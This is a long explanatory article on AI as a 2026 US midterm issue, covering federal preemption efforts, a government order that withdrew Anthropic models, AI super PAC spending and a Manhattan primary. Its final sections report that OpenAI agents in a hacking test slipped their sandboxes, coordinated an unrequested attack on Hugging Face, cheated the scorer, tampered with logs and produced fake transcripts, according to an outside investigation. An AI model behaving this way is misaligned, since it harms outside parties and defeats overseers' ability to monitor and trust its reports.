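# AI as an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections

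## The 2026 midterms and US policy on AI before the campaign

In September 2026, about seven weeks before the US midterm elections, fear of what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do became a campaign issue. Candidates in several states had already been campaigning on data centers, the buildings full of servers that AI depends on, and their effect on electricity bills. The new alarm began with a researcher's resignation and a call by the heads of rival AI companies for slower development. Leading Democrats proposed new rules, and some Republican candidates ran on safeguards. President Donald Trump called the fears a hoax, and conservative commentators called the alarm manufactured. On election day, 3 November, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the vote as the first test of how voters felt about the AI race.

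Few people who work on campaigns had planned for this. In the spring, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, predicted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* that AI would be "background music" to worries about the economy and would reach voters through data centers and the protection of workers. In late July, Axios' *100 days out from Election Day, our insider shares his intel* (2026), by the reporter Hans Nichols, covered the polls, gasoline prices, the war in Iran and redrawn district maps, but did not mention AI.

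*Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) relayed a Politico report of 17 September that Democratic strategists in three top-tier House races had privately advised their candidates to stay out of the debate over AI. The strategists feared that technology groups would spend heavily to defeat anyone who talked about regulation. Such money usually goes through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. One super PAC with backers from the AI industry had raised $125 million by the spring.

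### What was at stake on 3 November

Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, 35 of the 100 in the Senate, and 39 governorships. Trump's party, the Republicans, held both chambers of Congress, but their House lead in early September was only 219 to 214, with two seats vacant. One vacancy was in a safely Democratic district, so the Democrats needed a net gain of three more seats for a majority, according to Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026).

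The Senate looked much harder for Democrats to win. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats held 47, counting two independents who sided with them. Because a Republican vice president would break any tie, Democrats needed a net gain of four seats. Republicans were defending 22 seats and Democrats 13, but only one Republican incumbent, Susan Collins of Maine, was running in a state Trump had lost in 2024. At least two of the four gains would have to come from solidly Republican states.

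The historical pattern still favored the Democrats. The president's party has lost House seats in 20 of the 22 midterms since 1938, according to Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections* (2025). In both exceptions, 1998 and 2002, more than 60% of the public approved of the president. The losses occur partly because a winning presidential candidate helps weaker candidates from the party win seats, which they must defend two years later without that help. Unpopular presidents also affect turnout, since their opponents have more reason to vote than their supporters do. In 2018, during Trump's first term, Republican House candidates received 11.9 million fewer votes than in 2016, a drop of 19%. The Democratic total fell by less than 2%, and the Democrats gained 41 seats.

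By September 2026 Trump's approval rating was in the mid to high 30s, gasoline prices and mortgage rates had risen, and the conflict with Iran was unresolved. Nine states had redrawn their district maps, which Nichols estimated would gain the Republicans six to nine seats. Brookings still expected the Democrats to gain 25 to 30 House seats, for reasons that did not include AI. A Democratic victory in November would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that AI had influenced votes.

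Winning a chamber would matter a good deal for AI policy. The winning party takes over the chamber's committees, and it can block the president's bills and hold hearings on what the administration has done. By the summer of 2026, the administration had done a number of unusual things with AI.

### Light federal rules and a fight with the states

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI. On 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected federal AI bills listed one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. More ambitious bills had stalled, including one introduced in the fall of 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

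The Trump administration preferred light regulation of AI. Trump had promised in the 2024 campaign to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so. His later orders called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, sped up permits for data centers and opened federal land to them.

Meanwhile, states were passing their own AI laws, and the administration set out to stop them through federal preemption, in which a national rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The moratorium would have lasted ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on it, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. A second attempt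 to attach preemption to a bill that year also failed.

In December 2025 Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that directed officials to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold federal funds from them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the government has to win in court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a lawsuit can attack only one law at a time and that the plaintiff must prove the law unconstitutional. In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general was still proposing rules to carry out that state's AI act, as the law firm Proskauer noted. Sanders and Schneier (2026) therefore seem to overstate the order's effect in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* when they write that it "neutered" the states' ability to regulate. The administration also put direct political pressure on its Republican allies in Florida and Utah,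 according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

By then the White House had turned back to Congress with a legislative framework, published on 20 March 2026, that called for a federal statute to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a draft that would allow preemption for three years, and state lawmakers were again worried about losing their powers, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over preemption could block federal legislation that the country needed for other reasons.

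### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Alongside this campaign against regulation, the administration was getting involved in the release of individual frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies can build them, and in the United States OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were clearly ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at cybersecurity also made it a potential hacking tool. The announcement set off the process that led to a new executive order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House nearly signed a version in late May and then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed an almost identical text on 2 June.

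In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Officials also had to work with AI companies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered. The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

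That clause reflected the law as well as the administration's preferences. According to the legal site Just Security, a compulsory permit system without a statute behind it would have immediately faced court challenges. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, saw the order as an attempt to reconcile a dislike of regulation with a real security problem.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a mandatory directive under export controls, the rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country and including its own employees, from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable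 5, the public version of Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for all customers.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak," a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that it turned up minor weaknesses other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it acted under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

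The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Lawyers doubted that export controls fit the case. The apparent theory was the "deemed export," under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review objected that the responsible bureau had itself said that potential access alone is not a release. The government could in principle have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created that category. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the lack of formal testing or an agreed threshold, and said that hostility between the administration and Anthropic made the motive hard to judge. The two had been fighting since February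 over the company's work for the Defense Department.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted them and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had also changed its plans by then. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. The administration approved a wide release on 8 July. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

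In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues from these events that a company that has watched a rival lose its best products overnight is not free to refuse a request. Conner also raised a hypothetical electoral danger. Because the rules were secret, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, with early access to new models, and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Conner acknowledged that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The evidence for calling this a licensing system is suggestive but limited, consisting of one forced withdrawal and one delay that a company agreed to. The secrecy is easier to establish, since Conner (2026) still could not tell readers which models the framework covered or who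 had access to it in *The Many Open Questions*, a mid-October analysis for the legal site Lawfare.

### Four worries behind one backlash

Reporters and politicians speak of a "backlash" against AI, but the word covers at least four different worries. Someone furious about an electricity bill may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control, and a governor who stops the construction of data centers has not regulated the models that run in them.

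Fear for jobs is the broadest of the four. *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026) cites a survey in which 70% of participants thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates. When Urwin wrote in March, the effect on employment was still muted and seemed to show mainly in companies hiring fewer recent graduates. But voters had heard the warning from Anthropic's chief executive that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

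Electricity bills are linked to data centers, the warehouse-like buildings full of servers on which AI and much of the internet run. According to GZERO Media, US electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centers accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand. This does not mean they caused 40% of the price rise, since fuel and grid costs also affect bills. Neighbors also object to data centers' use of land and water and to their noise, which one resident quoted by Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, compared to "a plane in the sky that never lands." Sanders and Schneier found progressives and Trump supporters turning out against the same projects. States and towns can make the companies pay for their power or impose a data center moratorium, a temporary ban on building more. A moratorium differs from a pause, which is a temporary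 halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, and from a slowdown, which would only lower the pace of that development.

Concerns about harm to children mostly involve chatbots already in use. In several wrongful-death suits involving teenagers, plaintiffs have alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach." California has passed a law on companion chatbots. Legislatures can pass such laws without taking a position on how fast frontier AI should advance.

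Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a vast scale, either from people using frontier AI to mount cyber, chemical or biological attacks or from the systems escaping human control. Neither Urwin nor Sanders and Schneier, writing in March, listed it among the issues that troubled voters or should trouble them. AI agents made the risk easier to picture. These are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a command line, so their mistakes can be actions as well as wrong answers. Over the summer, Toluse Olorunnipa wrote in The Atlantic, the public learned that "swarms" of agents had escaped their test environments and carried out hacking attacks (reproduced in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms*, 2026). Proposed remedies include testing before release, third-party oversight (inspection of a company's models and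 safety practices by outsiders), a slowdown and a pause. Conner, who wants Congress to write rules for frontier AI, conceded that they would not be enough to calm the public, whose distrust was increasingly expressed as anger at data centers.

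## AI as a campaign subject from late 2025 to August 2026

At the end of 2025 the Democrats had no common position on AI, and their likely 2028 presidential contenders disagreed about it. Two swing-state governors were courting the industry. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania said in September that "the future of AI will run through Pennsylvania" and promoted investments there by companies such as Amazon, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*. In October Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan celebrated a multibillion-dollar OpenAI project as the largest in her state's history. She expected it to create 2,500 union construction jobs, just over 450 permanent jobs on the site and 1,500 more in the community.

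Some construction unions sided with the governors. Brent Booker, the president of the Laborers' International Union, said that data centers were coming and that union members should build them. The Teamsters, who feared for their drivers' jobs, wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania supported them, but Shapiro's spokesperson would not say whether the governor agreed.

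The left of the Democratic Party argued for restraint. In December Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, called for a moratorium on building the data centers behind what he called an "unregulated sprint" to develop AI. He was the first member of Congress to back one, and most of the Democrats whom reporters asked about it rejected the idea. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York blamed chatbots for children's suicides and data centers for soaring electricity costs, but her spokesperson declined to say whether she supported a moratorium. Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted more regulation and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

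Some candidates took the middle position that data centers should pay more, which did not require a view on AI itself. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in November 2025 after a campaign about the cost of living, in which she said that data centers should "pay their fair share" for electricity. GZERO Media suggested that other Democrats could copy her. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, who was running for reelection, promised to make data centers pay more tax.

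### The first AI platforms

By February 2026 several Democrats had gone further and put AI regulation at the center of their campaigns. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* described four of them, including Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, whose plan for AI and children's online safety would ban cellphones in classrooms and stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals. Luke Bronin, a House candidate in Connecticut, proposed taxes to spread the wealth AI creates, along with retraining and spending on education and infrastructure. In Mississippi, Evan Turnage, who had worked on antitrust for Senator Elizabeth Warren, campaigned on how the government should regulate AI.

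The fourth was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for a House seat in Manhattan. His plan was the broadest, covering children's safety, data privacy, deepfakes, data centers, jobs and the safety of frontier models. According to Axios, he was the only one of the four with a platform on frontier models. The others mostly addressed worries about children and work.

Bronin and Turnage were both trying to unseat long-serving members of their own party, and the strategists Axios interviewed described AI as a generational issue. One of them, Andrew Mamo, said that "the next generation of Democrats" understood what AI would do to the economy and childhood. At this stage, candidates were campaigning on AI to stand out from other Democrats at least as much as to attack Republicans.

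National leaders were slower to take a strong stand on AI. In late March, Sanders and Schneier still found few who had, and they saw an opening for an enterprising candidate from either party. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reported that by June James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was calling for stricter rules on the environmental impact of data centers. Bove also saw a risk for Democrats, because many of the voters most anxious about AI already supported the party and could leave it. In a Brookings analysis, 62 of the 100 counties whose workers were most exposed to AI had voted Democratic in 2024. Democrats also had no advantage in public trust on the issue. In an NBC News poll in March, 20% trusted Republicans to do a better job of governing AI and 19% trusted Democrats.

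### Governors turn on data centers

Positions on data centers changed faster than positions on AI. Politicians of both parties had welcomed the projects for their tax revenue and construction jobs, but by August many were backing away. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* described "stark reversals" by two Democratic governors. JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked the state's tax breaks for data centers. Shapiro's administration was railing against "irresponsible" data centers less than a year after his boast about Pennsylvania's future. The change Axios recorded in Shapiro was in tone, and he was still among the Democrats reluctant to back a moratorium.

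New York went furthest, with a one-year moratorium on hyperscaler data centers, the very large ones that the biggest technology companies use. Ocasio-Cortez, who had avoided the question in December, was now leading a moratorium bill in the House. Khanna had also changed his position and supported a halt to construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

Candidates for state office and the Senate, including Republicans, were often bolder than the presidential hopefuls. Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause" on data centers, which put Shapiro under pressure from his right as well as his left. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium, and Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, proposed a conditional moratorium.

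Candidates who opposed data centers did not always win, however. In Utah's Republican primary in June, the state legislator Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over Stratos, a huge data center project that had angered residents because of its size and demand for water. Moore won without publicly opposing the project. He called data centers important to national security and said that local communities should have a say over their water, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

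### Leading the Future and the crypto model

The AI industry was building a fund to influence candidates while they were still working out what to say about AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025 with $100 million promised by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the network would support friendly politicians in both parties, oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, and side with the White House adviser David Sacks on regulation. The political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead it.

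Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes one theory of why it began. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the founders were reacting to Anthropic. Anthropic had tentatively supported a California bill on advanced AI in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and later endorsed other state rules.

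The founders took their method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent against politicians who wanted strict rules for crypto and supported friendly candidates of either party. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, and a major bill on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, later became law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Much of such a fund's power comes from the warning it gives to politicians it has not yet targeted.

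Leading the Future has the same structure as Fairshake and shares a strategist with it, according to the group's page in a spending tracker by the technology writer Molly White (Citation Needed, *Leading the Future*). A lead committee collects the money and passes it to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

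The $125 million that reporters often cite for Leading the Future is the organization's own total for what its super PAC, affiliates and nonprofits raised in the second half of 2025. The Washington news site NOTUS found that the lead super PAC reported $50.3 million in its filing with the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. Nearly all of that came from four gifts of $12.5 million each. The donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife, Anna.

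Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the lead committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, all but about $500,000 of it from the same four people. By then the network was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully account for the difference because the nonprofits can keep their donors secret.

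The organization says it wants a national framework for AI regulation. NOTUS calls that phrase an industry euphemism for preventing states from enforcing their own AI laws. Vlasto told CNBC that the group did not oppose state laws and pointed to one in New York that it supports, though that law's history is more complicated than he suggested.

Meta put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills and another $65 million into two PACs, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help.

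Even so, AI had not overtaken crypto as a source of political money. Through the first quarter of 2026, crypto companies had given Fairshake $82 million for the midterms, while technology and AI companies had given Leading the Future $50 million, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*.

### The money for safety rules

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. Former House members Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. The network campaigns through three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; and Public First PAC, which works with both.

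Carson told NOTUS in January that the crypto industry's method would fail with AI because everyone has a view on the technology and "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public on it." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his point is a reasonable explanation of why Fairshake had an easier task, since few voters would have noticed what Congress did about stablecoins.

Anthropic is the network's best-known donor. On 12 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action. The company wanted more transparency about frontier models, export controls on AI chips, rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. On 21 July, it gave another $20 million. In its second announcement, Anthropic (2026) called transparency alone "insufficient" and said that governments should be able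 to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and eventually slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe.

Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect such rules would help Anthropic's business. Anthropic had already said in its February announcement that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and that the transparency rules should spare smaller developers.

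The company also says that neither gift may be used to influence an election, but a large gift for public education can free other money for campaigning. In the second quarter of 2026 Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which exists to influence elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, and the public does not know who most of them are.

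Some people at Anthropic gave directly to the super PACs, which must by law disclose their donors. Citation Needed lists $3.15 million from six of them between 4 May and 22 June. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900. Employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed, so support for the two networks did not divide strictly by company.

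By 30 June Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC supported by technology workers, had nearly $400,000 in hand. Leading the Future's lead committee still had $31.5 million after transferring $20 million to its affiliates during the quarter.

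AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million by mid-August and had already spent $55.5 million on federal races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). The total is higher with nonprofits included. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors by late September. The center wants stricter limits on political money and treats people from OpenAI and Anthropic as part of one industry buying influence over its own regulation.

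Both networks had strong win-loss records in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, two had yet to face voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. In Texas, where the networks spent early, American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in congressional races through mid-March, according to the Texas Tribune.

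These records are weak evidence of the money's effect because, as Kovacevich pointed out, AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. A close open-seat race with heavy spending on both sides would be a better test. There was one such race, and it accounted for a large share of the two networks' total spending.

### The Bores primary in New York

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary can expect to win the seat. The candidates to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring, included Bores; Micah Lasher, also a state assemblyman, who had Nadler's support; and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.

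Bores, a former computer engineer, had worked for the data company Palantir and said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. He was best known for the RAISE Act, a New York law on frontier model safety that he championed in the Assembly. Before signing it, Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements for AI companies and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supported the weaker version and, according to CNBC, opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one.

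Bores became the network's first target. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against him, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Eurasia Group's Noah Daponte-Smith said in the spring that Bores could now present himself as the victim of "a small group of AI oligarchs."

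Spending then rose quickly. A week before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, put it at $7.6 million against Bores and more than $10 million for him, with another $3.5 million pledged by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and investor in Anthropic. By Citation Needed's count, Think Big ultimately spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $13.2 million to elect him. Rogelberg gives a higher figure for Bores, $19 million, because she includes all the super PACs that favor safety rules. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

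The Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, which cites the advertising tracker AdImpact. AI money was only part of the total. A super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. Including the attacks on Bores, outside groups spent about $18 million in Lasher's favor and roughly $19 million in Bores's. Bores might have been heavily outspent if Leading the Future had been the only AI group in the race.

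Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind, and Schlossberg was a distant third. In his victory speech Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supported a data center moratorium, so his AI policies were much the same as those of the man Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat. Lasher was also the expected winner, with the retiring incumbent's support. The result is therefore weak evidence of how voters viewed AI regulation.

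Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash nearly got him elected to Congress. That is plausible, but Bores also benefited from a great deal of supportive advertising during the same months, and it is impossible to tell from the result alone how much each helped. Asked about Bores's loss, Vlasto said only that his organization would continue to support candidates who wanted a national framework.

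For other politicians, the more important question was whether regulating AI had become politically risky. Bores had warned during the race that the spending would scare legislators away from the subject. Kovacevich thought it was partly intended to do this. In his view, Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would attack anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's involvement, while Public First wanted them to know they would have help.

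Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate on the same day after campaigning openly against AI super PACs. He said he would keep working on the same issues. Public First Action reported $20 million in new donations in the ten days around the New York primary, which its organizers attributed to anger at the industry's spending. Carson promised that no official who backed safeguards would "stand alone." The industry had reason to be cautious, and Sledge suggests that the New York primary led it to take a less public role before the general election.

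### Sanders's pause and the August survey

In December 2025 Sanders proposed a data center moratorium. By August 2026 he had gone much further and demanded a pause in AI development itself, calling on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control."

Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they agreed with Sanders, whether they supported a data center moratorium, and whether they worried that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. About half did not reply, including former vice president Kamala Harris, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg. Only one answered the question about Sanders's proposal directly, and no one endorsed it.

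The direct answer apparently came from Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, whose comments were the only ones Axios received that resembled criticism. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said. He then called for a plan to meet the country's energy needs, faster permits, and a requirement that technology companies pay for upgrades to the power system. These measures address a problem with data centers but would do nothing about machines that humans cannot control.

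Several others also responded without saying whether they supported a pause on AI. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said there should be no data centers in communities that did not want them. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff mentioned her moratorium bill and declined to comment on halting AI. Khanna said that he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and that it should develop in line with the principles of the pope's first encyclical on the subject. Senator Chris Murphy's office sent a post in which he harshly criticized the companies and dismissed talk of ethical AI as "whitewash."

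The survey is a useful baseline for September because Axios asked most of the party's likely candidates the same question just before the alarm began. Their public answers may have differed from what they thought. Almost none of them attacked Sanders either. The idea was no longer confined to the left, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced a week earlier that his company had temporarily paused some of its training.

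Some Democratic strategists thought the silence was a mistake. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called the party "overly cautious" and worried that Vice President JD Vance might endorse a data center moratorium before most Democratic contenders did. Carlson guessed that the contenders were waiting for the 3 November election results before committing themselves.

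## The summer's AI break-ins and the warnings of 8 to 13 September

The Democrats who were waiting for the election before taking a position on AI had less time than they thought. When the warnings began on 8 September, the public had already heard about AI agents breaking into other people's computers. The worst of those break-ins happened in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running many agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from everything outside. The agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, and hundreds of them, without being asked to, joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data.

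The best account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment for the work and published the report on 26 August. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

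Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, added in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI at first thought that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, though on both accounts their aim was a better score.

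The incident showed that separate sandboxes had failed to keep agents apart, and that agents could work together for days against a target outside their task. It also exposed a problem with supervising agents by reading their records, since 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fake.

It did not show that AI agents are hostile to people. METR attributed the behavior to cheating on a test, nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. The agents were also taking a test of hacking, so their behavior is weak evidence of how agents would act in ordinary office work. METR's view was also incomplete. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators wrote that they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions.

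Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed break-ins by its own models by the beginning of August, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted, and Meta and Google had disclosed similar cases by mid-September. METR said it had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings.

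### Pressure inside the companies

Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than a thousand people who worked at frontier AI companies signed an open letter to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the blogger thezvi soon counted 1,224 (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

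The signatories wanted the government to make sure that a slowdown would be possible later if the technology got ahead of the people building it, but they did not ask for an immediate one. They mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, so that progress keeps accelerating. The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from this letter.

AI companies that worried about the speed of development had strong reasons not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which all of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but whichever company slowed first would lose ground to the others. By then, roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. American companies and officials also feared losing the lead to China, whose freely downloadable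 models were catching up.

By early September, even senior people at these companies were publicly complaining about the race. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

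### Coxon's resignation

Two days after Pachocki's post, on the evening of Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had been hired to make models more capable, not to work on their safety. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data.

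Coxon wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. In a second post he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded measured in the press were more frightened in private.

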